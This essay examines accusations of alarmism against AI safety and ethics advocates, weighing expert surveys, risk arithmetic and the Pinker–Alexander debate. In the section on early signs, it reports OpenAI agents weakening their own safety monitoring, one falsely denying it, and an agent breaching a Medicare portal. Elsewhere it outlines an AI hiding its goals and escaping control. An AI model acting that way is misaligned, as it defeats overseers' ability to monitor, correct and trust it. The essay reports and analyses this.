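# Charges of alarmism against AI safety and ethics advocates, and the use of labels such as "technofascism"

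## Who accuses whom, and what alarmism means

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have argued about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and about those who warn of its dangers. Critics call them alarmists, meaning that they present a danger as more likely, worse or nearer than the evidence supports. Some critics also say that the warnings serve AI companies, are paid for by rich donors, or provoke violence. People who warn about the political power of technology companies face a similar charge, especially when they use the word "technofascism", a disputed term for authoritarian rule that combines state power with that of technology companies or technical experts.

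### The groups

AI safety advocates campaign or do research to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Their most serious worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. It also notes the strong influence of effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with money and careers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the most influential donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Both invested early in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

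The advocates disagree about how great the danger is. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Even if Kokotajlo is exaggerating, Hubinger may well not be.

AI ethics advocates work mainly on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Safety researchers ask whether a system will stay under control, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests it serves. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the two as "often opposing camps" with some concerns in common. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. Yet 51% of the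 4,564 authors with at least two papers had work that touched both fields. The 51% figure probably overstates the overlap, because one keyword from the other field's list could be enough to classify an author as "mixed".

The best-known petition of the safety movement contains the same mixture. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter has 31,810 signatures. It warns of losing control of civilisation, but also of propaganda and the automation of jobs, and it objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The first work in its notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a founding text of the ethics side.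 Its authors were not persuaded, and replied with their own statement about the harms AI was already doing.

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with few restrictions. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) treats the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as the model text for this view. In the manifesto, published in October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that more technology can solve any material problem. Members of an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, bonded over shared scorn for "decels" and "doomers", according to DT Next's *The Automation Race*. "Doomer" is a mostly pejorative word for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. It is unclear how many people belong to e/acc. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, doubts on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet that it has more than a very few notable members. The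 word "doomer" has spread far beyond the movement, and super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) now use it against the whole safety community.

AI companies appear on both sides of the dispute. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading laboratories signed it (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Meta's leaders did not sign it. Three years later The Philadelphia Inquirer listed both OpenAI and Meta among the backers of super PACs that attack "doomers".

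Elon Musk is even harder to classify. His money launched the Future of Life Institute in 2015, as the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* in April 2023, and he now owns an AI company. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, Musk called the affair a "psy op" (quoted in Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*). That same month, he joined Amodei and Altman in endorsing ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

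Critics of technology companies' power begin by asking who owns and controls the technology. Some talk of a tech oligarchy, meaning rule or outsized political influence by a few very rich owners. These critics overlap heavily with ethics advocates, and Oldenburg and Papyshev group both as "critical AI scholars". They can also dismiss other people's warnings. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, names the concentration of power and "surveillance capitalism" (profiting from data about people's lives) as the real dangers, and treats talk of extinction as an ideological distraction from them.

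The accusations run in nearly every direction. Andreessen said in 2023 that the regulation safety advocates wanted could produce "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" (Fortune, 2023). The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. Andreessen wants far less restraint on AI, and Ball wants the public to challenge what the industry says, but both suspect that fear of AI benefits established companies. Ethics advocates say that safety advocates draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Critics on the engineering side complain that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a system.

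Safety advocates accuse each other too. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies". Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accuses people who allege a coordinated influence campaign of running one themselves. Many of these people have ties to the industry or the White House.

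### What alarmism means

A warning about the future is a claim about how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it would come. Calling someone an alarmist means saying they overstated at least one of these, given the evidence they had at the time, and it helps to ask which.

On the day the extinction statement was released, InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* reported that others in the field were cautioning "against alarmism". The one-sentence statement is explicit about severity, but it gives no date or probability and claims only that the risk is high enough to deserve priority. The press release's headline went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", so someone could sign the statement and still think the headline was overstated.

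*AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is far more specific. For the severity, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long attack on AI doom, with the forecast's grimmer ending, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and drones finish off the survivors. For the probability, he cites one of the co-authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three. For the imminence, he gives 2027 and remarks that it was about six weeks away. When the forecast was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but the passage Pinker quotes sets the killing in mid-2030. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, the authors will have been wrong about timing, or at least unlucky, but critics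 will still need to address the severity and probability.

Probability is the hardest of the three to check afterwards. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance by some date, another gives it 1%, and the date passes without it happening. The first forecaster thought that outcome 80% likely and the second thought it 99% likely, so an observer who began with equal trust in both should now favour the second by only about five to four. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, that is weak evidence that the person who warned of it was an alarmist, unless they had called it nearly certain.

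People also switch from one component to another without noticing. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The two reports need not conflict, because the newspaper was writing about imminent danger and the survey result, as Alexander gives it, has no time frame.

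*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) keeps the components separate. In this study, 272 experts assessed 24 risks for the period from late 2025 to late 2030, assuming that nobody would add new AI-specific safeguards. For each risk, they divided their probabilities among five levels of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel gave the catastrophic level at least a 10% chance. That level covers economic loss and damage to institutions as well as physical harm, so a campaigner who reported this as a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 would be alarmist about severity. The numbers are also averages of what the experts believe, and the study warns against reading them as real-world frequencies.

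Much of the dispute over who is an alarmist arises because the two sides often lack a common standard of evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the reasoning of people who differ about AI risk, records the view that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. By that rule, any probability given for human extinction is illegitimate, whether it is 80% or 1%. The signatories of the pause letter put the burden of proof on developers, who they say should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive. A warning backed by argument and analogy but no past case is speculation under the first rule and reason enough to wait under the second.

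### Three kinds of accusation

In everyday speech "alarmist" also implies a wish to frighten people, so the word tends to combine several complaints. Weiss-Blatt, for example, says in her article that the pause letter contained no evidence of an existential risk, and that for some campaigners panic is a product and a source of income. She also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called the rhetoric of doomers "dangerous and unethical".

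Critics who say the evidence is missing are claiming that the warning is false, or at least unfounded. Settling that requires examining AI systems, forecasts and the arguments behind them. Critics who point to income are questioning the speakers' motives, and the relevant facts are who pays whom and what the speakers said before they had anything to gain. LeCun objects to the warning's effects, including what people do after hearing it and what gets neglected in the meantime.

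Suppose a roofer who wants the job tells a homeowner that the roof will leak by winter. The roof may still be rotten. A neighbour with nothing to sell may sincerely give the same warning about a sound roof. The homeowner can learn something about the roofer from the roofer's accounts, but has to inspect the roof to find out whether it will leak. Whether the warning makes the homeowner panic is a separate matter, because a true warning can do that as easily as a false one.

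The extinction statement is a real example of this. Altman, whose company might gain from seeming frighteningly powerful, signed the same words as Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely. Whether the statement is true doesn't depend on which of them signed it.

Motive matters because most people cannot check claims about advanced AI and have to rely on someone's word, and the word of an interested party deserves less weight. But a financial interest does not show that a claim is false. Johnston describes the core of the September 2026 attacks on safety advocates as the contention that anyone who follows the money will conclude that the advocates' concerns are not "grounded in reality". In their defence, Alexander points out that Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars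 in shares by resigning. Both facts are good evidence of sincerity, but they have no bearing on whether Amodei and Coxon are right.

Popularity is no better a guide to whether a warning is true. In an "availability cascade", a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it, and this can happen as readily with a true warning as with a false one. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the surge partly as such a cascade.

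### The main events

- On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause.
- On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement.
- In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would favour it.
- In April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and industry figures blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".
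- Also in April 2026, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and government agencies, published a manifesto that critics called technofascist.
- In September 2026 Coxon's resignation set off a wave of concern about AI and then a backlash against safety advocates, during which President Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".
- In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in midterm elections in which, by the account of the newsletter Transformer, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring stricter safety rules did well.

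## The charge that the warnings are wrong

Critics who think the warnings about extinction are false, or at least unfounded, have two main arguments. One is that nobody has evidence for the warnings. The other is that people raised similar alarms about older technologies and earlier AI models, and the harms they predicted didn't happen.

### The argument from missing evidence

When Evan Hubinger posted his estimate of more than 10% on X in September 2026, some critics objected to the number itself. The engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that most people hear "10%" from an Anthropic scientist and take it for an expert estimate, though nobody has the relevant expertise. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise says that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly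 as follows:

1. A probability deserves trust only if it rests on past cases, on a mechanism that researchers understand, or on early signs that the event is coming.
2. AI has never caused an extinction, and no field has a track record of predicting one.
3. The mechanisms on offer involve machines that nobody has built.
4. The early signs have not appeared.
5. So a figure like 10% is a feeling, and people who present it as an estimate overstate the danger.

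Premise 2 is true, but it would be true however dangerous AI was, because nobody would survive to record the first case. The dispute is over premises 1 and 4.

The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, would say that premise 1 is too demanding. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its rocket seals warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, though they had no large statistical trials to cite. NASA launched anyway, and seven people died. NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, that the risk was nearer one in 100. Price argues that people must often make choices using rough, contested probabilities, because going ahead is also a choice.

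The comparison makes AI forecasters look somewhat better informed than they are. The engineers had designed the part they were worried about, as Price acknowledges, and could inspect seals from earlier flights, whereas nobody can inspect a superintelligence. But premise 1 can't be right as it stands, because it would rule out any estimate for a new technology until after the first disaster. A looser version, that thin evidence should make people less sure of their numbers, is hard to dispute, but it counts against very low numbers as well as high ones.

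The spread of published estimates supports the looser version of the charge. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the industry's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, lists Dario Amodei's estimate as 10–25% and Yann LeCun's as under 0.01%. Both men know the technology about as well as anyone does, and their estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand. The paper also reports that, as of March 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of those percentage points.

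Critics can also misstate the warnings. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later gives the date as 2030, which shortens Hubinger's timeline. The objection about timing applies better to Jacob Coxon, who told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects that scenario but accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks.

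### What AI researchers believe

Advocates often defend the numbers by pointing to surveys of AI researchers. The best known come from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace is lead researcher. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted that October, reused nearly all the questions from 2016 and 2022 but drew its sample from six leading publication venues, up from two. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers. Of these, 2,778 answered, or about one in seven.

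AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways. One version asked respondents for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, 72% of respondents wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

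Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined a 2023 invitation to take the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming headline. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how people would die out.

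Dietterich's first complaint doesn't apply to the wording above, which leaves respondents free to think that nobody will ever build such a machine. His doubt about careful analysis and van Erven's about mechanism still apply. The phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is also a problem, because a respondent who expects machines to take control but leave everyone alive could give a high probability. Headlines that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity left out the part of the question about disempowerment.

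The survey's results also depend on who answered. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she gets too much email, and suspects that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard. She pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, the share of invited researchers giving at least 10% would drop from around 40% to under 6%. That assumption is surely too extreme, but self-selection can have a large effect. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap between that figure and 16.2% to who chose to attend, along with changes to the question and more than two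 years of AI progress.

Grace defends the surveys on the grounds that people ought to know whether AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She seems right on that narrow point. The surveys are good evidence that the worry is common in the field. They are weak evidence about the risk itself, since the respondents had no more past cases to count than Hubinger did. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Some respondents' low estimates may therefore come from unfamiliarity, though people who were already worried are also the most likely to have studied the concepts.

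### Have the early signs appeared?

Premise 4 is easier to check. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi says the theory of AI doom requires three things that nobody had observed: sustained self-improvement by AI systems, strategic awareness in those systems, and lethal, unfixable misalignment (a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people want).

He argues that attempts at self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that humans devised every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. He adds that progress was getting more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

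The MMLU figures are poor evidence because scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure without a ceiling. It tracks how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that models finish in half of their attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reported that this time was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models. AI systems also make discoveries of their own. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, notes that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

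Later results have undercut El Louadi's evidence of diminishing returns, but they don't refute his narrower claim that no system repeatedly redesigns itself without people directing the work. Progress on longer tasks and new theorems makes that kind of self-improvement more plausible, but isn't an example of it.

He also gave "None observed" as the current impact of superintelligence misalignment. No superintelligence existed, so the entry was close to true by definition, but ordinary AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) have since misbehaved. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor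 but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases that bear more directly on the theory. Agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

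Korman's sceptical *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) treats the Medicare breach as proof that the real danger from AI is mundane, and argues that the laboratories' fixation on "a coming machine god" makes that danger worse. The breach does little to settle the disagreement with safety advocates, because an agent that stops at nothing to finish its task would break into a portal, and so would a carelessly supervised program with too much access. The weakened monitoring and the false denial fit the safety advocates' theory somewhat better, because it predicts that capable agents will come to treat oversight as an obstacle. Even so, two cases that the developer caught and disclosed are far from misalignment that kills people or that nobody can fix. A fair version of premise 4 for late 2026 would be that some early signs have appeared in mild forms, but the most important ones have not.

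### Crying wolf

The second argument concerns the record of earlier alarms. At The New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024 the investor Sarah Guo played down such fears, saying that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world too. The journalist Kevin Roose told the same panel that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems kept coming out and kept not ending the world. As premises:

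1. People have repeatedly warned that new technologies, including earlier AI models, would bring catastrophe.
2. The catastrophes did not come.
3. When warnings of some kind keep failing, further warnings of that kind deserve little belief.
4. Today's warnings about AI are of that kind.
5. So they deserve little belief.

Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains could drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which did kill people, but neither group expected humanity to end. Fear of the Large Hadron Collider is a closer match to warnings about AI. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the machine because he feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists responded with a detailed safety case and supported it almost unanimously. Surveys show that AI researchers have not united behind a comparable safety case.

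The most frequently cited false alarm about an AI model is about GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019, supposedly because it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI said it was worried about misuse, such as mass-produced fake news and spam. It published the full model later that year, and GPT-2 seems to have done little harm. OpenAI may have been too cautious about that model, but nobody was predicting that it would cause extinction, so the case is little evidence against people who predict extinction from AI.

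Critics also cite the pause letter of 2023. The laboratories ignored it and trained systems much more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe has followed. The letter contains no forecast that the next model would be catastrophic, and no date for any harm. The signatories wanted assurance of safety before such systems were trained, and the lack of a catastrophe doesn't refute that demand. Still, they asked every laboratory in the world to stop immediately, so the public could reasonably conclude that they expected trouble soon.

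Some proposals from that year now look less reasonable. The Future Society, a policy organisation, wanted developers to suspend or withdraw models that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". The rule would have applied above a level of computing power that Meta had already exceeded with a model anyone could download. The models it treated as potentially dangerous turned out to be fairly harmless. This is probably the critics' best example, although it was a proposed rule and not a prediction. Critics seldom cite a dated forecast of catastrophe that has failed, and some of the forecasts they mock cannot be judged yet. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within five to twenty years, so his forecast cannot fail before 2043.

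Safety advocates sometimes bring up the millennium bug, the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, and many people remember the episode as a panic, although programmers had spent years and governments had spent billions fixing the problem. A warning can look false afterwards because people acted on it. Advocates can't defend the pause letter this way, however, because nobody paused.

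### The arithmetic of false alarms

A long run of alarms that come to nothing may be compatible with good judgement. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p. The precaution is worth taking when the expected loss, p × L, is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/L. A town that can prevent $50 million in flood damage by building a $1 million wall should build it if the chance of the flood is above 2%. If the wall would stop only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 4%.

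A well-calibrated forecaster is one whose 10% events happen 10% of the time. If such a forecaster warns a town whenever the chance of a flood reaches 10%, about nine in ten warnings will be false alarms, but the town should still listen to all of them.

A run of harmless outcomes does give some evidence about who is right. An advocate might put the risk of disaster at 10% on each of ten separate occasions, and a sceptic at 1%, with no disaster on any of them. The probability of ten harmless outcomes is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, if the advocate is right, and 0.99^10, or about 0.90, if the sceptic is right, which gives odds of about 2.6 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. An observer who began by trusting both equally should now give the sceptic a 72% chance of being right, which still leaves the advocate a 28% chance. If the advocate had said 50% each time, the probability of ten harmless outcomes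 would be about one in a thousand, and the observer should give the advocate almost no chance of being right.

The calculation assumes that the ten warnings are independent and that the risk is the same each time, and neither assumption fits AI well. Warnings about successive models rest on much the same theory, so if the theory is wrong they all fail together, and ten releases amount to fewer than ten tests. Most safety advocates also think the risk was tiny for early chatbots and will grow as systems approach and pass human ability. On that view, the harmlessness of GPT-4 is almost no evidence about the danger of a superintelligence. Sceptics may fairly reply that this makes the theory hard to test until it is too late to act on the result.

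None of this shows that 10% is right, either. Someone who warned every year of a 10% chance of a Martian invasion would face the same modest penalty after ten years without one. The arithmetic removes one bad reason for dismissing a warning, but anyone who wants to raise or lower the 10% has to look at the evidence about AI.

### How low the bar should be

For extinction, L is enormous, so C/L is very small. This is the core of Price's reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI doom. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors, for example, accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal. As a rough upper limit on the AI risk that people could ignore, Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight,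 which he estimates at about one in ten million. He concludes that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to dismiss the danger, and that experts who do so should first ask how likely they are to be wrong.

The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasons similarly, though he is not convinced that the danger is great. He had always worried more about climate change, and he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He notes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

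An obvious objection to Price's argument is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are huge, anybody can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price concedes that the point is reasonable but thinks it does not apply to AI, because experts' probabilities are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on the numbers that Gold calls vibes. If Gold is right, a sceptic can say that the experts' 10% is no better founded than the mugger's threat, though I would not go that far.

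 The experts at least know the technology, and the mugger knows nothing.

The size of C also matters. Funding a few dozen mathematicians costs almost nothing next to the loss at stake, so even a small probability of that loss justifies it. A long halt to AI development could mean losing cures and economic growth, so justifying one requires a higher probability or a good reason to think the halt would work. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines this trade-off by asking how high a probability of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. Price's bar sets when people should take a danger seriously, but not how much they should give up to avoid it.

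### Pinker against Alexander

Most of these arguments came up in an exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in autumn 2026. Pinker had doubted AI doom in print since 2018. On 20 September Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any offence but still called most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. Alexander replied at length in October, and Pinker answered in November.

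Pinker's first argument is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from mice to humans to gods. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, similarly argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts.

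Alexander replies that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of human level. He adds that mental abilities tend to correlate in people, rats and primates, and that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

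Alexander has the better argument on whether AI will surpass people. Pinker's point about experiment is stronger against the next claim, that a very intelligent AI could kill everybody. A system that has to test its weapons in a laboratory needs time, equipment and some way of avoiding notice, however clever it is.

Alexander then argues that if failed forecasts count against people who warn about AI, they should also count against people who reassure. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better. The 2022 dispute was partly about whether larger models would be able to do sums such as two trophies plus one, and GPT-4 did them easily. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". But these forecasts were about what AI can do, and someone can be wrong about that and still be right that it won't exterminate anyone.

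Pinker's best argument is about long chains of assumptions. In a 2023 passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused believers of adding "one dubious assumption after another". His November reply puts numbers on this, according to a condensed Chinese translation, 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026) ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"). For AI to wipe out humanity:

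1. Someone must build a superhuman AI that can invent the necessary weapons.
2. It must acquire the goal of killing everyone.
3. It must hide that goal from its makers and escape their control.
4. It must get the means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on remote islands, in bunkers and in submarines.
5. It must overcome governments, armies, health services and other AI systems.
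6. It must carry out the whole plan without a serious mistake.

Each of the six links would need a probability of about 82% for their combined probability to be 30%, because 0.82^6 is roughly 0.30. If each had a probability of 50%, the combined probability would be only 1.6%.

The multiplication is correct, but each figure must be the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. An AI that has already deceived its makers and escaped is more likely than an average AI to get hold of weapons, so judging each step in isolation makes the final probability too low. Steps 5 and 6 also overlap, and splitting one difficulty into two steps makes any outcome look less likely. Pinker is most persuasive on the fourth step. Killing everyone is much harder than causing a terrible catastrophe, and many people who give high numbers for "doom" may not have thought about the submarines.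 Permanent disempowerment, the other half of the AI Impacts question, would not require killing everyone.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, relays some later points in the dispute. Pinker dismisses probabilities of doom as "moods with decimal points" and takes comfort in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply. His answer is more worrying because this could happen without a robot uprising, if companies and governments find it convenient to let AI run more and more of the supply chain.

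Both men think AI is dangerous and governments should regulate it. Pinker's method also leaves more risk than his tone suggests. Treating each of the six links as a coin flip still gives a probability of 1.6%, far above Price's threshold of one in ten million. For the total to fall below that threshold, each link would need a probability of about 7% or less, given that all the earlier ones had come true.

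## The charge that fear of AI serves the companies that build it

Many critics ask who profits from the warnings and spend little time on how likely the harms are. Their accusation has two versions, which people often conflate. In the marketing version, a company that calls its product dangerous makes it look powerful, which attracts customers and investors. In the regulatory-capture version, fear leads governments to pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

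The marketing version of the charge depends on how buyers and investors react to warnings, so it could be true even in a country with no AI laws. To assess the regulatory capture version, anyone can look up what the laws require and whom they cover.

### How fear could sell AI

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) gives the clearest account of the charge that warnings about AI work as marketing. AI companies have spent enormous sums on a technology whose business model is still speculative, and investors will keep paying only if they believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Warning that it could kill everyone makes it sound that powerful, and implies that it can also handle routine office work. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks that warnings from people like Coxon and Amodei help to sell AI "intentional or not", but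 that the risk may still be real.

Writers on the left make a similar case. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The word fits a critic who accepts a company's claims about its product's power and adds only that the power is frightening. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of rogue AI agents generate press and impress investors. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, makes both versions of the accusation, saying that apocalyptic claims build market hype and steer government regulation, "based on literally nothing".

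Most of these writers don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Ball thinks Silicon Valley spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and did it so well that the companies now seem to believe it themselves.

The evidence that fear attracts investors or customers is thin. None of these writers identifies an investor who bought shares, or a customer who bought a subscription, because of a warning about extinction. Serazio's own research suggests that the companies prefer reassuring messages in the publicity they pay for. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, in advertisements that offered help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. Investors may find danger more exciting than customers do, though.

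Anthropic's growth also doesn't settle whether fear of AI serves the companies that build it. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that by August 2026 the company was earning money at a rate of $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. So the warnings have not ruined the business. But Kahn attributes the growth partly to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, and programmers can judge whether those work without relying on the company's warnings.

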